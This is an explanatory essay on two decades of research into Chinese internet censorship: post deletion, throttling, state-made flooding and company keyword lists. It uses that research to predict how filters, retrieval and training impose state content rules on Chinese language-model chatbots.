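# What two decades of measured internet censorship predict about state control of language models

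## How censorship is delegated in China and how a chatbot is built

The Chinese state does some of its internet censorship directly, mainly through the Great Firewall, which has blocked foreign websites at the national border since the late 1990s. It leaves much of the rest to the companies that run Chinese websites and apps, which must keep forbidden material off their services. Outside researchers have measured the results since the 2000s by recording which posts disappear, which sites load slowly and what the government publishes in bulk. In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba, three of the largest of these companies, released chatbots to the public. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write by predicting text. Companies that run chatbots in China must also enforce the state's content rules, so the earlier measurements may help predict how these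 chatbots will behave.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" A true answer would say that on the night of 3 June the army forced its way into central Beijing and killed hundreds of people at least. Chinese platforms have suppressed that answer for as long as they have existed. A chatbot service can suppress it at several points. A filter may detect the place and the year and reject the question before the model receives it. If the question gets through, the service may search the web, but a search engine that has already dropped the relevant pages will return little about the event. The model may decline to answer because its developer trained it to, or it may produce a paragraph about China's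 stability since then. It may also lack information about the event because its training text contained few accounts of it. If the model does begin a true answer, a second filter may remove it from the screen partway through. In most of these cases the user sees an apology or a bland paragraph and can't easily tell what caused it.

### Who sets the rules and who carries them out

Under delegated enforcement, the state sets content rules and makes private companies responsible for carrying them out. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe how companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, monitors the companies. The CAC shares the job of deciding what to censor with the Communist Party's Propaganda Department and other bodies. Margaret Roberts, a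 political scientist who has studied the system for years, told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that the censors typically work for the social media companies.

The practice goes back to the first years of the Chinese internet. In 1996 the founder of one company told a reporter how she handled discussion groups that became too political: "I cut them off." ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* recounts the remark and describes how blogs, search engines and social networks then hired staff to read what their users wrote. Machines have since taken over some of this work. WeChat, the messaging app, can compare an image with a database of forbidden ones and block it if it matches. Companies were running automatic filters well before any of them had a chatbot.

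An amended Cybersecurity Law with heavier penalties came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the US Library of Congress's *China* (2026). Article 69 covers companies that fail to stop or remove prohibited content. In severe cases, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, they face fines of up to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) and the shutdown of their apps. Alibaba or ByteDance could easily afford the fine, so the shutdown is presumably the stronger deterrent. Enforcement is routine. In 2025 local branches of the CAC summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), though the campaign also covered data security and personal information. Individuals who break the rules risk fines, interrogation or jail, according to Cybersecurity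 for Democracy's *The Locknet*. Separate rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend the same scheme to chatbots.

Delegation makes it harder to infer the state's intentions from what is removed. Chinese law prohibits, for example, speech that "harms the interest of the nation" (Roberts 2017, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*), and each company has to decide what that covers. A nervous company will remove too much, while another may remove too little because moderators cost money and heavy censorship annoys users. Criticism of the government is common on Chinese platforms, and scholars have usually attributed this to deliberate strategy or a lack of capacity. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, objects that most such explanations leave out the companies in between. Chatbots raise the same problem, because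 if one answers a question that another blocks, the two companies may just have read the same vague rule differently, and the state may have no view on the question.

### Deletion, throttling and flooding

Studies of Chinese platforms have mostly looked at three practices. Deletion is removing a post, or blocking it before it appears. Throttling is making information slower or harder to reach without making it unavailable. Roberts (2014) recounts in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* that after Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google's social network, so both still worked for patient users. Flooding is publishing large amounts of state-made content to crowd out or distract from other content. In an example Roberts takes from government propaganda documents, a local government that wanted to build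 a controversial chemical plant collected scientific studies that played down the environmental damage, passed them to as many newspapers as it could, and hired sympathetic experts to post in online forums.

Roberts herself divides censorship differently, into fear, friction and flooding, and much of the later literature uses her division. Fear is the threat of punishment for speech. It requires people to know what is forbidden, and in China it falls mainly on journalists, activists and users with large followings. Friction is anything that makes information take more time or money to get, and Roberts likens it to a tax. Flooding is distraction or dilution, much as above, although her 2014 version of the theory also applied it to companies and interest groups that push their own material.

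| Practice | Roberts's category | Narrower term |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing a blogger over a post | Fear | (none) |
| Removing a post | Friction | Deletion |
| Stopping a post by keyword before it appears | Friction | Deletion |
| Slowing down a website | Friction | Throttling |
| Blocking a foreign site that users can still reach with special software | Friction | Throttling |
| Moving pages down the search results | Friction | Throttling |
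| Paying people to post distracting comments | Flooding | Flooding |

The main difference is that friction includes both deletion and throttling. Roberts reasonably groups them because censors rarely remove every post on a topic, so a reader who keeps looking will probably find another and lose only some time. This reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, which gives the user one answer. If the service removes that answer, the user has to think of rephrasing the question or going elsewhere. A removed answer also leaves different evidence from one that is merely hard to obtain, so deletion and throttling are worth separating for chatbots.

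None of the narrower terms corresponds to fear, because fear acts on people and those terms describe actions on information. Fear applies to a model's developer rather than to the model, through the penalties that make delegated enforcement work.

### From the prompt to the answer

The word "chatbot" can refer to a model or a service. The model is the trained network that produces text. The service is the app or website that runs the model, with any filters and search added. DeepSeek is the name of a company, its models and its app, so a statement that "DeepSeek refuses" to discuss something may be about the network or the software around it.

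In a service with all the usual parts, a prompt first goes through the input filter, which is separate from the model and can block the prompt before the model writes anything. The simplest kind looks for listed words or combinations of words. Yu reports in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company, presented its own keyword filter when it launched its language model in June 2023. A keyword filter should treat the same sentence the same way every time until someone changes the list.

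The next step is retrieval, in which the service searches for documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The service first decides whether to search. If it does, it may send the user's words to the search engine unchanged or write several queries, and then it collects the results. A company can intervene here by limiting the sources or by ending the exchange once it sees the results. It may not need to intervene if platforms have already deleted the relevant posts and the search engine has dropped the relevant pages, because the answer will then reflect that earlier censorship even though nobody has changed the model.

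The model then writes its answer piece by piece, from the prompt and any documents that came with it. It chooses each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An answer that openly declines the request, such as "I can't discuss that", is a refusal. If the answer withholds what the user asked for without openly declining, it is a deflection. For example, a deflection of the 1989 question might describe the architecture of the square or praise the country's development since then.

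The output filter comes last. It is a check outside the model that can stop or remove an answer while the model is writing it or afterwards. It can catch what prompt screening misses, because harmless questions can have forbidden answers. "Who is the leader of China?" names nobody, but any correct reply has to name Xi Jinping. Models also make things up, so an operator can't foresee everything they will write. Chatbots display text as they produce it because users dislike waiting. A service can hold the text back until the filter has checked it, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or show the text at once and sometimes have to remove it after users have seen it.

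### How the model was made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it taken from the internet, and picks up its languages and most of its knowledge in the process. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers typically start by showing the model examples of instructions properly followed, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer they want. Developers everywhere use these methods to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb, for example, and a Chinese developer can also use them to teach the official position on Taiwan.

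Unlike post-training on political questions, which is deliberate, pretraining can introduce control that nobody at the company intended. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some information, such as information about protests, largely absent from the Chinese text that developers train on, and that government positions appear in widely used training data. Deletion and flooding may therefore have shaped a model years before anyone decided to build it. Developers can also select the data deliberately. During a 2025 CAC campaign against the misuse of AI, according to the regulator's own report, the company BaiChuan dropped "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for what it collected from the web. Ablove and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove all objectionable material from collections of this size, which seems right, though a developer could remove much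 of it.

### What stays in a downloaded model

Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run without the developer's service. A downloaded model keeps the effects of pretraining and post-training, because they are in its parameters, but it runs without the company's input filter, output filter and search system, which remain on the company's servers.

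In early 2024 Yu put the same political questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and to the companies' own services in China. Yu at one point calls the Hugging Face versions "uncensored", which is too strong, because they lack the filters but keep any political post-training. The comparison also assumes that both sides run the same model, which an outsider should check because companies often update their services. A business that builds a downloaded Chinese model into its own product also leaves the Chinese filters behind but keeps the results of the Chinese training, perhaps without having thought about either. ChinaFile's *The Locknet Leaks Out* mentions, for example, Nvidia software that contains a version of a DeepSeek model.

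To predict the behaviour of chatbots from the older record, we therefore need to know which of these parts will implement the state's requirements and which of them leave a trace. A trace is evidence, visible to a user or an outside tester, that control was applied and where.

How a chatbot is built matters to delegation because the company and the state may want different kinds of censorship. A company that could lose its app needs a block that works every time. Ablove and colleagues argue that post-training can't provide one, since trained refusals are inconsistent and users keep finding ways around them, so companies will add filters. The state has a reason to prefer censorship that users don't notice. As Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, people who notice censorship often go looking for what it hides. A blocked prompt or a vanishing answer is easy to notice.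 A gap in the training data is harder to spot because the model just seems not to know very much, and sometimes that is the real explanation.

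## What studies of deleted posts found

Deletion is easier to measure than most kinds of censorship because a published post has an address, and anyone who recorded the address can check later whether the post is still there. Researchers have also posted their own test messages, extracted lists of forbidden words from apps and read records that employees leaked, but each method misses some censorship.

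| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revisiting published posts | Which posts disappear, and how soon | Posts that a filter stopped before they appeared, and posts that people were afraid to write |
| Posting test messages | What happens to a message from the moment someone submits it | Subjects that nobody thought to test, and the treatment of well-known users |
| Extracting keyword lists from an app | The exact words that trigger a filter | Deletion by human readers, and lists that stay on the company's servers |
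| Reading leaked records | The orders that a company's censors received | Anything that the leaker did not copy or the company did not write down |

### The same text on 15 blog services

In 2007 a Beijing lawyer, Liu Xiaoyuan, told Rebecca MacKinnon of the University of Hong Kong that he kept his blog on about a dozen hosting services because they all seemed to censor different things. To check this, her team posted 108 passages from news stories, blogs and chatrooms on 15 services that operated in China. *Studying Chinese blog censorship* (MacKinnon, 2008) reports that the strictest service censored more than half of the passages and the most lenient censored one.

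No item was censored by all 15 services. The most widely censored item was about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and 13 services censored it, according to Radio Free Asia's *How China Censors Blogs*. Twelve censored an item on Tibetan independence, and nine censored one about the Tiananmen Mothers, who lost relatives in the 1989 crackdown. Some services deleted a post without explanation, while others put an apology in its place, hid it from the public or replaced the forbidden words with asterisks. MacKinnon replaced the companies' names with letters in her published chart, in case the authorities punished the lenient ones.

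An earlier test of automatic filters had found similar variation between services. OpenNet Initiative's *Bulletin 008* describes testing three blog services by trying to post 987 words from a filter list for the chat program QQ. Blogbus filtered 18 of them, Blogcn 19 and Blogdriver 350.

In *China's Censorship 2.0*, MacKinnon (2009) concluded that the companies' own choices make a significant difference to what people can say online. Her test can't show why the companies differed. The lenient ones may have cared more about their users, or they may have been bad at censoring.

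### How quickly posts disappear

To time a deletion, a researcher has to keep checking the post. Early studies of Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, could time deletions only to within hours or days. One of them, by Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012), found that some sensitive words made deletion more likely and that posts from Tibet and Qinghai were deleted more often than posts from other provinces. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) wanted to time deletions to within minutes. Weibo limited how often anyone could query it, so they focused on users whose posts had been deleted before. They started with 25 users who wrote about sensitive subjects, then added others whom those users often reposted and whose own posts were repeatedly deleted, reaching a total of 3,567.

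From 20 July to 8 September 2012, their program requested each user's latest posts once a minute and collected 2.38 million. When a post vanished, the program requested it again by its number. The error "post does not exist" could mean that the user had deleted it. The error "permission denied" meant that Weibo still held the post but had hidden it, which users could not do themselves. Weibo had hidden 4.5% of the posts this way. Another 8.3% were gone, but the error message did not show why.

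Almost 30% of the confirmed deletions happened within half an hour of posting, and more than 90% within a day. Deletions were most common five to ten minutes after posting, though Weibo removed a few posts after a month or more. In over 82% of cases, the reposts of a deleted message disappeared within a few minutes of one another, which suggests that a moderator who found one used a search tool to remove the rest.

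Weibo also stopped some posts before anyone else could read them. When Zhu and colleagues submitted posts with words from published lists of banned terms, Weibo responded in three ways. Sometimes it rejected the post with a message that it broke the rules. Sometimes it blamed "server data synchronization" and asked the user to wait a minute or two; a post containing "falun" then took more than five hours to appear. In the remaining cases, the author saw the post as published and got no warning. The researchers could detect the deletion only by looking for the post from a second account, which led to an error page.

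These rates are for people who often write about forbidden subjects. WeiboScope, a Hong Kong project, tracked about 300,000 accounts with large followings and recorded 54 "permission denied" posts on 20 July 2012. Zhu and colleagues recorded 1,056 that day from about a hundredth as many accounts.

### Collective action or criticism

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, argued that Chinese censors mainly try to stop people from organising. On this account, censorship depends on a post's collective-action potential, which is how far it could help people organise, whether or not it criticises the government. Most researchers had previously assumed that the censors remove criticism of the state.

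Researchers copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, reaching most of them before the censors did, and then checked back repeatedly to see which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. They deleted 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had expected to be most sensitive, compared with 17% for the medium group and 16% for the low group, a surprisingly small gap if censors were targeting sensitive topics.

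The event under discussion made much more difference to whether censors deleted a post. King and colleagues identified 87 bursts of online discussion and the event behind each. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved offline protest or crowds, someone who had organised people in the past, or nationalist feeling that had led to protest before. On average, the share of posts deleted during a burst was 27 percentage points higher than at other times for collective-action events, 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

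After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, and people rushed to buy salt. The posts about it were among the most heavily censored bursts, although they had nothing to do with politics. Censors also removed posts on a local site that supported Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner. The central government backed him, but censors probably removed the posts because he had a record of organising people.

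King and colleagues then compared posts for and against the state. Censors removed about 80% of both the critical and the supportive posts on three clear cases of collective action, which were Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing. They removed about 10% of each on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. One post that survived accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and said political reform had stopped after Tiananmen. The two exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors deleted at a high rate with or without a burst of posts.

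A government might tolerate criticism because complaints about corrupt or incompetent local officials help its leaders identify whom to replace before people protest. Qin, Stromberg and Wu likewise conclude from Weibo data that the state weighs threats to its stability against the value of information from ordinary people.

### Posting at random

The 2013 study could include only posts that had appeared. If filters were stopping most criticism before publication, censors would have had little left to delete and would have looked tolerant. To address this, King, Pan and Roberts submitted their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). Between April and July 2013 they sent 1,200 posts to 100 sites, which carried most of the country's blog posts and included its largest microblogs. Native speakers wrote every post by hand, using real posts as models.

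Each account posted about two current events, one with collective-action potential and one without. It supported the government on one, chosen at random, and criticised it on the other. Randomisation rules out the possibility that people who write about protests differ in some other way that attracts censors. Posts about the collective-action events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be missing afterwards. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no measurable difference.

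The experiment also showed that the earlier method had missed posts that were blocked before publication. Sixty-six of the sites held at least some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40% of all the test posts, and 63% of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of the total. The earlier result still stood, because the automatic review was almost useless for finding collective action. It relied on keywords, so it could hold a post praising a campaign against corruption because the post contained the word "corruption". It held posts that favoured the government slightly more often than posts that opposed it.

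To see how sites choose their filters, King and colleagues built a Chinese discussion forum, kept it closed to the public and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The software came with automatic review switched off, but a site owner could turn it on for particular words, users, internet addresses or hours of the day. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors in all.

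Government-run sites held posts for review most often and private sites least often. King and colleagues attribute this to differences in who gets punished. A government employee who lets through a call to protest may lose their job immediately, while a private company needs users and is seldom shut down over one mistake. The researchers conclude that the state lets companies choose their methods and still gets uniform results because human censors correct the filters' mistakes.

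The evidence for uniform results is weaker than the evidence about collective action. Testing 1,200 posts on 100 sites gives an average of 12 per site, too few to tell how strict any one company was. MacKinnon tried 108 items on each service and found huge differences in what survived. Both findings could be right if companies roughly agree on what to target but differ in how hard they try to remove it.

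Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much of the work people do. King and colleagues thought that human censors read most posts. Zhu and colleagues calculated that reading all 70,000 posts a minute on Weibo would take 1,400 people at a time, or 4,200 over three shifts, and concluded that the company must rely heavily on automation. They may differ because they studied different platforms. The 2013 study by King and colleagues covered blogs and forums and left out short posts like Weibo's. A filter that picks out suspicious posts for people to check would fit both accounts.

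### Objections to the collective-action claim

The definition of a collective-action event is broad. One of the four events in the 2014 experiment was the release of an album in which Ai Weiwei describes his imprisonment. It qualified because he had organised people before, but the deletions would also fit the theory that censors simply target dissidents. The other three events involved unrest: a land dispute in which villagers seized a local Party secretary, the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had burned herself to death in protest, and a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people. Deletion rose for those too, so the result doesn't depend on the album.

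Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, challenge the claim that censors tolerate criticism. The Chinese government often invites comments on its policies, and they argue that criticism it has asked for may survive where other criticism would not. This is a serious problem for the 2013 study, whose examples of tolerated criticism came largely from policy debates. The objection is weaker against the 2014 experiment, which also used the rape case of Li Tianyi, the son of a well-known army performer, and the investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan. The government is unlikely to have invited comments on either, and critical posts were censored no more often than supportive ones.

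Censors may also treat some kinds of criticism differently from others. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, gave about 60 media professionals a survey experiment that separated complaints about the government's performance from challenges to the Party's right to lead. They were inclined to allow the complaints and block the challenges, and were far more likely to censor a text that combined the two. If working censors think the same way, a study that counts all criticism together will make the system look more tolerant than it is, because most of what it counts will be complaints about services. But Shao's participants were only saying what they would do, and King and colleagues found that some posts attacking one-party rule stayed online.

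Zhu and colleagues found that the leading topic among deleted posts was a protest in the city of Qidong on one day, but judicial independence, freedom of speech or abuses of the one-child policy on other days. These lists can't confirm or refute the claim because they leave out the posts that survived. Freedom of speech could be the most common subject among deleted posts even if most posts about it stayed up. The speed of deletion is also inconclusive. Heavy deletion began after about an hour for the Qidong protest and after 33 hours for the one-child policy, which fits the claim, but it began after only 47 minutes for a sex scandal. Zhu and colleagues think that censors act fastest when a subject becomes popular across Weibo.

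### Records from inside Weibo

All of these studies infer the state's wishes from what companies did. Leaked records offer a way to check that inference. *The Business of Censorship* (2016), published by the press-freedom group Committee to Protect Journalists, describes logs that a former Weibo censor gave the group. Each log contains the orders for one shift. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* reports that, according to the former censor, the logs cover most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. They show a company trying to satisfy the authorities without discouraging its users from posting, though Weibo's parent company would not confirm that the logs were genuine.

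Miller, who has worked with leaked Weibo records, argues that censorship is incomplete mainly because of this conflict, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Miller also points out that Chinese platforms contain plenty of material that tries to organise opposition to the Party. On the collective-action account, censors should remove this material first.

A company's reluctance to delete posts could explain why so much criticism survives, but not why censors treated critical and supportive posts alike. If the state had wanted criticism removed and Weibo had wanted to do as little as possible, Weibo could have saved effort by leaving the supportive posts up.

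### How little the companies' word lists overlap

Some apps filter messages on the user's own computer, so researchers can extract the list of forbidden words. Knockel and colleagues found in 2011 that TOM-Skype, the version of Skype for China, did most of its filtering this way. Researchers extracted its list and that of Sina UC, another chat program. Citizen Lab's *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (2013), titled after a standard censorship notice, reports that only 3% of the words appeared on both lists. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, took this as a strong sign that each company had written its own list.

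Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues later found little overlap among the keyword lists of live-streaming apps as well. In mobile games, lists were similar mainly when the games had the same developer or publisher. Companies that block different words can still block the same subjects. People refer to the 1989 crackdown by its date, by the name of the student movement and by deliberate misspellings, so two companies could both block the subject without having any entries in common. A 3% overlap is good evidence against a central list of words, but we can infer little from it about whether the companies received the same instructions.

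Keyword lists also change with the news. While setting up their forum, King and colleagues obtained a list that a software provider had offered its clients in April 2013. It contained the filter words the researchers had inferred from their own experiment, except for those about events after that month. WeChat and Weibo adapted their censorship when the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, according to Citizen Lab's *Blake Miller*, a page listing one researcher's reports for the group. A keyword list is therefore out of date soon after someone extracts it.

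WeChat is harder to study because it filters messages on its own servers, so researchers have to send messages between test accounts and see which arrive. They found that it blocks some words only in combination, so a list of single words would miss much of what it blocks. Citizen Lab reported in 2016 that WeChat applied its keyword filter only to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. The filter still applied if the owner later switched to a foreign number. WeChat also blocked more keywords in group chats than in conversations between two people, which fits a concern with collective action.

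WeChat also analysed what its foreign users sent and used it to extend the filter for its Chinese users. In 2020 Knockel and colleagues sent politically sensitive documents and images between accounts with foreign phone numbers, and the files arrived normally. When the researchers then tested the same files on Chinese accounts, WeChat had begun to block them. Foreign users would have seen no sign that their messages were being used this way.

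### What may have changed since 2013

The variation between companies is well established, since researchers found it in blogs, chat programs and games over more than a decade. The speed of deletion is also well established, at least for the early 2010s, because King and colleagues studied different sites from Zhu and colleagues and also found that most deletion happened within a day. The claim about collective action has strong experimental support for the middle of 2013, a few months after Xi Jinping became president. It is less certain that censors have kept the same priorities since. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether language models draw the same distinction in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026).

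King and colleagues looked at one case that involved Xi directly. In December 2013 he visited a steamed-bun shop in Beijing, where he queued and paid for his own lunch. The visit set off a burst of discussion about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The researchers compared this burst with three others that year in which a sensitive subject came up without protest.

| Subject | Share of posts deleted |
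|---|---|
| Ai Weiwei and other artists with their cats | 6% |
| The 54-character name of a government office in Xinjiang | 10% |
| A woman who married for a view of the Potala Palace in Tibet | 12% |
| Xi's lunch, supportive posts | 14% |
| Xi's lunch, critical posts | 18% |
| Xi's lunch, posts that only described it | 21% |

The researchers read the similar figures for critical and supportive posts as further evidence that censors don't target criticism. The margins of error are wide, so a modest difference between the two could still exist. Posts about Xi disappeared more often than posts about the other subjects, even when they expressed no opinion. The posts about him concerned a single lunch, but the result suggests that mentioning the leader may itself make deletion more likely.

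Evidence from WeChat supports the same conclusion. Around the Party congress of 2017, WeChat blocked keyword combinations about Xi at higher rates than other kinds of content and kept them blocked the longest. It also blocked references to official policies and Party concepts, which could have blocked harmless and even supportive messages. Neither theory that King and colleagues compared in 2013 predicts this. A better explanation would be that the company was nervous about the congress and preferred to block too much.

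Censors have also targeted non-political content. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) covers posts that disappeared from WeChat's public accounts, which work much like blogs. The posts included political commentary as well as false stories and tabloid gossip that looked fairly harmless. Citizen Lab connects this with a government campaign against rumours. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common such deletions were.

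Some of the traces that researchers relied on have become less clear. In November 2014 Citizen Lab ran 2,429 keywords through Weibo's search box, as it had in May. Citizen Lab's *Tracing the Path of a Censored Weibo Post* (2014) reports that Weibo no longer displayed a notice acknowledging censorship, and that the number of keywords for which it claimed to find nothing had risen from ten to 784. A few of those searches may really have had no results, but users could no longer tell which.

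The state's instructions may have changed too. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities to the media and found that over the years the authorities banned fewer reports and more often gave guidance on how to cover them. If platforms have made the same shift, their deletion rates could fall even as control tightens.

King and colleagues concluded that people must have been doing most of the deleting, partly because no software of the time could have sorted posts so accurately. A keyword search for Zengcheng, where migrant workers rioted in 2011, would have returned posts about the town's lychee harvest as well as the riot. Someone had to read the posts to tell the two apart, which a language model can now do.

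## What studies of slowed access and state-made content found

Throttling, which Roberts counts as a form of friction, is harder to prove than the hiding of a post. When Weibo hid a post, researchers could record the error message left behind. A slow connection is weaker evidence because connections slow down for many reasons unrelated to censorship, and the user sees the same half-loaded page whatever the cause.

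### Slow connections across the border

Zhu, Man and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China*, measured how quickly data crosses national borders. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who timed Weibo's deletions.) In April 2019 they set up computers in 29 countries and regions to download a harmless file from one another. Connections were fast and steady in 23 of these places, but not in five African countries or mainland China. Unlike in the African countries, data in China was slow only on the way in, and data leaving the country moved about as well as anywhere else.

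The researchers then spent another 53 days testing connections to computers in 14 Chinese cities. They counted a connection as slow when it spent most of a 20-minute period below 1 megabit per second, which is far too slow for high-definition video. About 70% of the connections from abroad were slow for at least five hours a day. Connections within China had no lasting slowdowns. The shopping site eBay was slow for an average of 12 hours a day, while its Chinese competitor Taobao was hardly ever slow. Apple and Microsoft largely avoided the slowdowns because they served most Chinese users from computers inside China. The authorities can also supervise a company more easily when its computers are in the country.

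Several tests pointed to ordinary congestion. A censor would probably slow some kinds of traffic more than others, but ordinary web pages, encrypted pages and VPN connections slowed equally. (A VPN, or virtual private network, gets around the Great Firewall by routing a connection through a computer abroad.) Delays grew as more data was lost, as they do on a crowded network. The researchers also located the firewall's equipment along each route and found it at the bottleneck in only 34% of cases, although they could detect only one type of equipment.

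Other results are hard to explain by congestion alone. In 71% of cases the bottleneck was deep inside China, on networks that carry the much larger domestic traffic without trouble. *Characterizing transnational Internet performance in China* (APNIC, 2020), a summary of the research, calls this abnormal. Speeds also fell and recovered more abruptly than a whole country's traffic normally changes.

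Money is another possible cause. Three state-owned carriers control 98.5% of China's international capacity, and China Telecom, the largest, charges more for better connections. In a one-day test, its best service lost 3% of the data, only slightly less than the 5% lost by its cheapest. Zhu, Man and colleagues conclude that the cause is either government policy or the carriers' commercial interests, and that finding out which might take inside knowledge. The two are hard to separate when the state owns the carriers. If officials chose not to pay for more capacity, the congestion would be real, and no technical test could detect the intention behind it.

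Platforms can throttle a single post by leaving it up and showing it to fewer people. Outsiders can check for this in search, where a query either returns the post or doesn't. Citizen Lab's 2014 test of Weibo's search box is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring this kind of throttling, since a post missing from the search results could still have been visible to the author's followers. Recommendation feeds are much harder to test. A post may get few views because it was throttled or because it was dull, and only the platform knows how many people would otherwise have seen it.

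### What obstacles do to users

VPNs for Chinese users were free or cost up to about US$25 a month, yet only around 3% of the country's internet users regularly bought one, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). Either even a small price put people off, or they had little interest in uncensored content. To find out which, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already had a VPN and gave a random selection of the others a free one for 18 months.

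Only 55% of the students who received the VPN and nothing else activated it, while 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5% of the active VPN users regularly visited foreign news sites. Active users spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang couldn't see what the students looked at on those sites, so some may have come across news there.

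A second group received the VPN and, for two months, newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out how differently those sites reported sensitive events. The newsletters made little difference to what the group read. For the next two months, participants could earn US$2.50 per quiz by answering questions about articles on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. They began reading it, and many continued after the payments stopped. The lasting increase in reading averaged only 3.4 minutes a week across the whole group, but reading more than doubled in the week the Panama Papers appeared. At the end of the experiment, 23% of the group paid to keep the VPN.

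Fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A few dollars would hardly persuade someone who expected to get into trouble. The students also knew that the service logged their browsing, and most still used it to look at pornography at least once, although that may feel safer than reading about politics.

Reading foreign news made students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. Little of this spread to other students. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about that event correctly.

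Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters had already done that, so the experiment suggests that people also need a reason to start reading. The sample may also understate demand. At the more selective university, 22% of the participants already had a VPN, and excluding them removed the students who had shown the most interest in the uncensored internet.

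People behaved differently when the government blocked something they were already using. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. Hobbs and Roberts counted the people who still posted from the mainland, which now required a VPN. Average daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% remained. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings in a day.

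When China blocked Instagram, people who got a VPN just to see their photos again could also reach everything else behind the firewall, including political material, even if they weren't angry about censorship. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. New Twitter accounts from China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. An Open Technology Fund interview about the study describes a jump in views of Chinese Wikipedia pages on Tiananmen Square and Communist Party leaders.

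The protests alone probably did not cause the rush to Twitter, because they had begun three days earlier without causing one, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong.

The two studies fit together if people respond mainly to losing something they are used to. The students had lived for years without foreign news and didn't miss it, so gaining access to it changed little. Instagram's users lost an app overnight, and those who had been getting the most likes and comments were the most likely to regain access. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that the government may have slowed Google for years before blocking it fully to wean people off it without a rush for VPNs. Some of Chen and Yang's students also reacted to visible censorship, spending more time reading *The Economist* after they realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked it over its coverage of Chinese leaders.

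So quiet obstacles deter most people, and sudden, visible ones can provoke some of them. The evidence for this contrast is indirect, because neither study compared a slow and a sudden block of the same website. We can't tell how much of the reaction to the Instagram block came from its suddenness and how much from people's habit of using Instagram. The block also largely worked, since Instagram lost almost half its Chinese audience, and in the following months the government made VPNs harder to use.

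### Who writes the state's posts

Flooding is hard to study when the state hides that it wrote the content. Chinese internet users have long suspected that the government pays people to pose as ordinary citizens online, and they call these people the "50-cent party" after the supposed fee per post. Most journalists and scholars assumed that the 50-cent party's job was to argue with the government's critics.

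In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In many of them, people reported the posts they had written as proof of their work. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Government offices had written over 99% of these posts, although the state delegates the deletion of posts to companies. The contributors included the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents per post.

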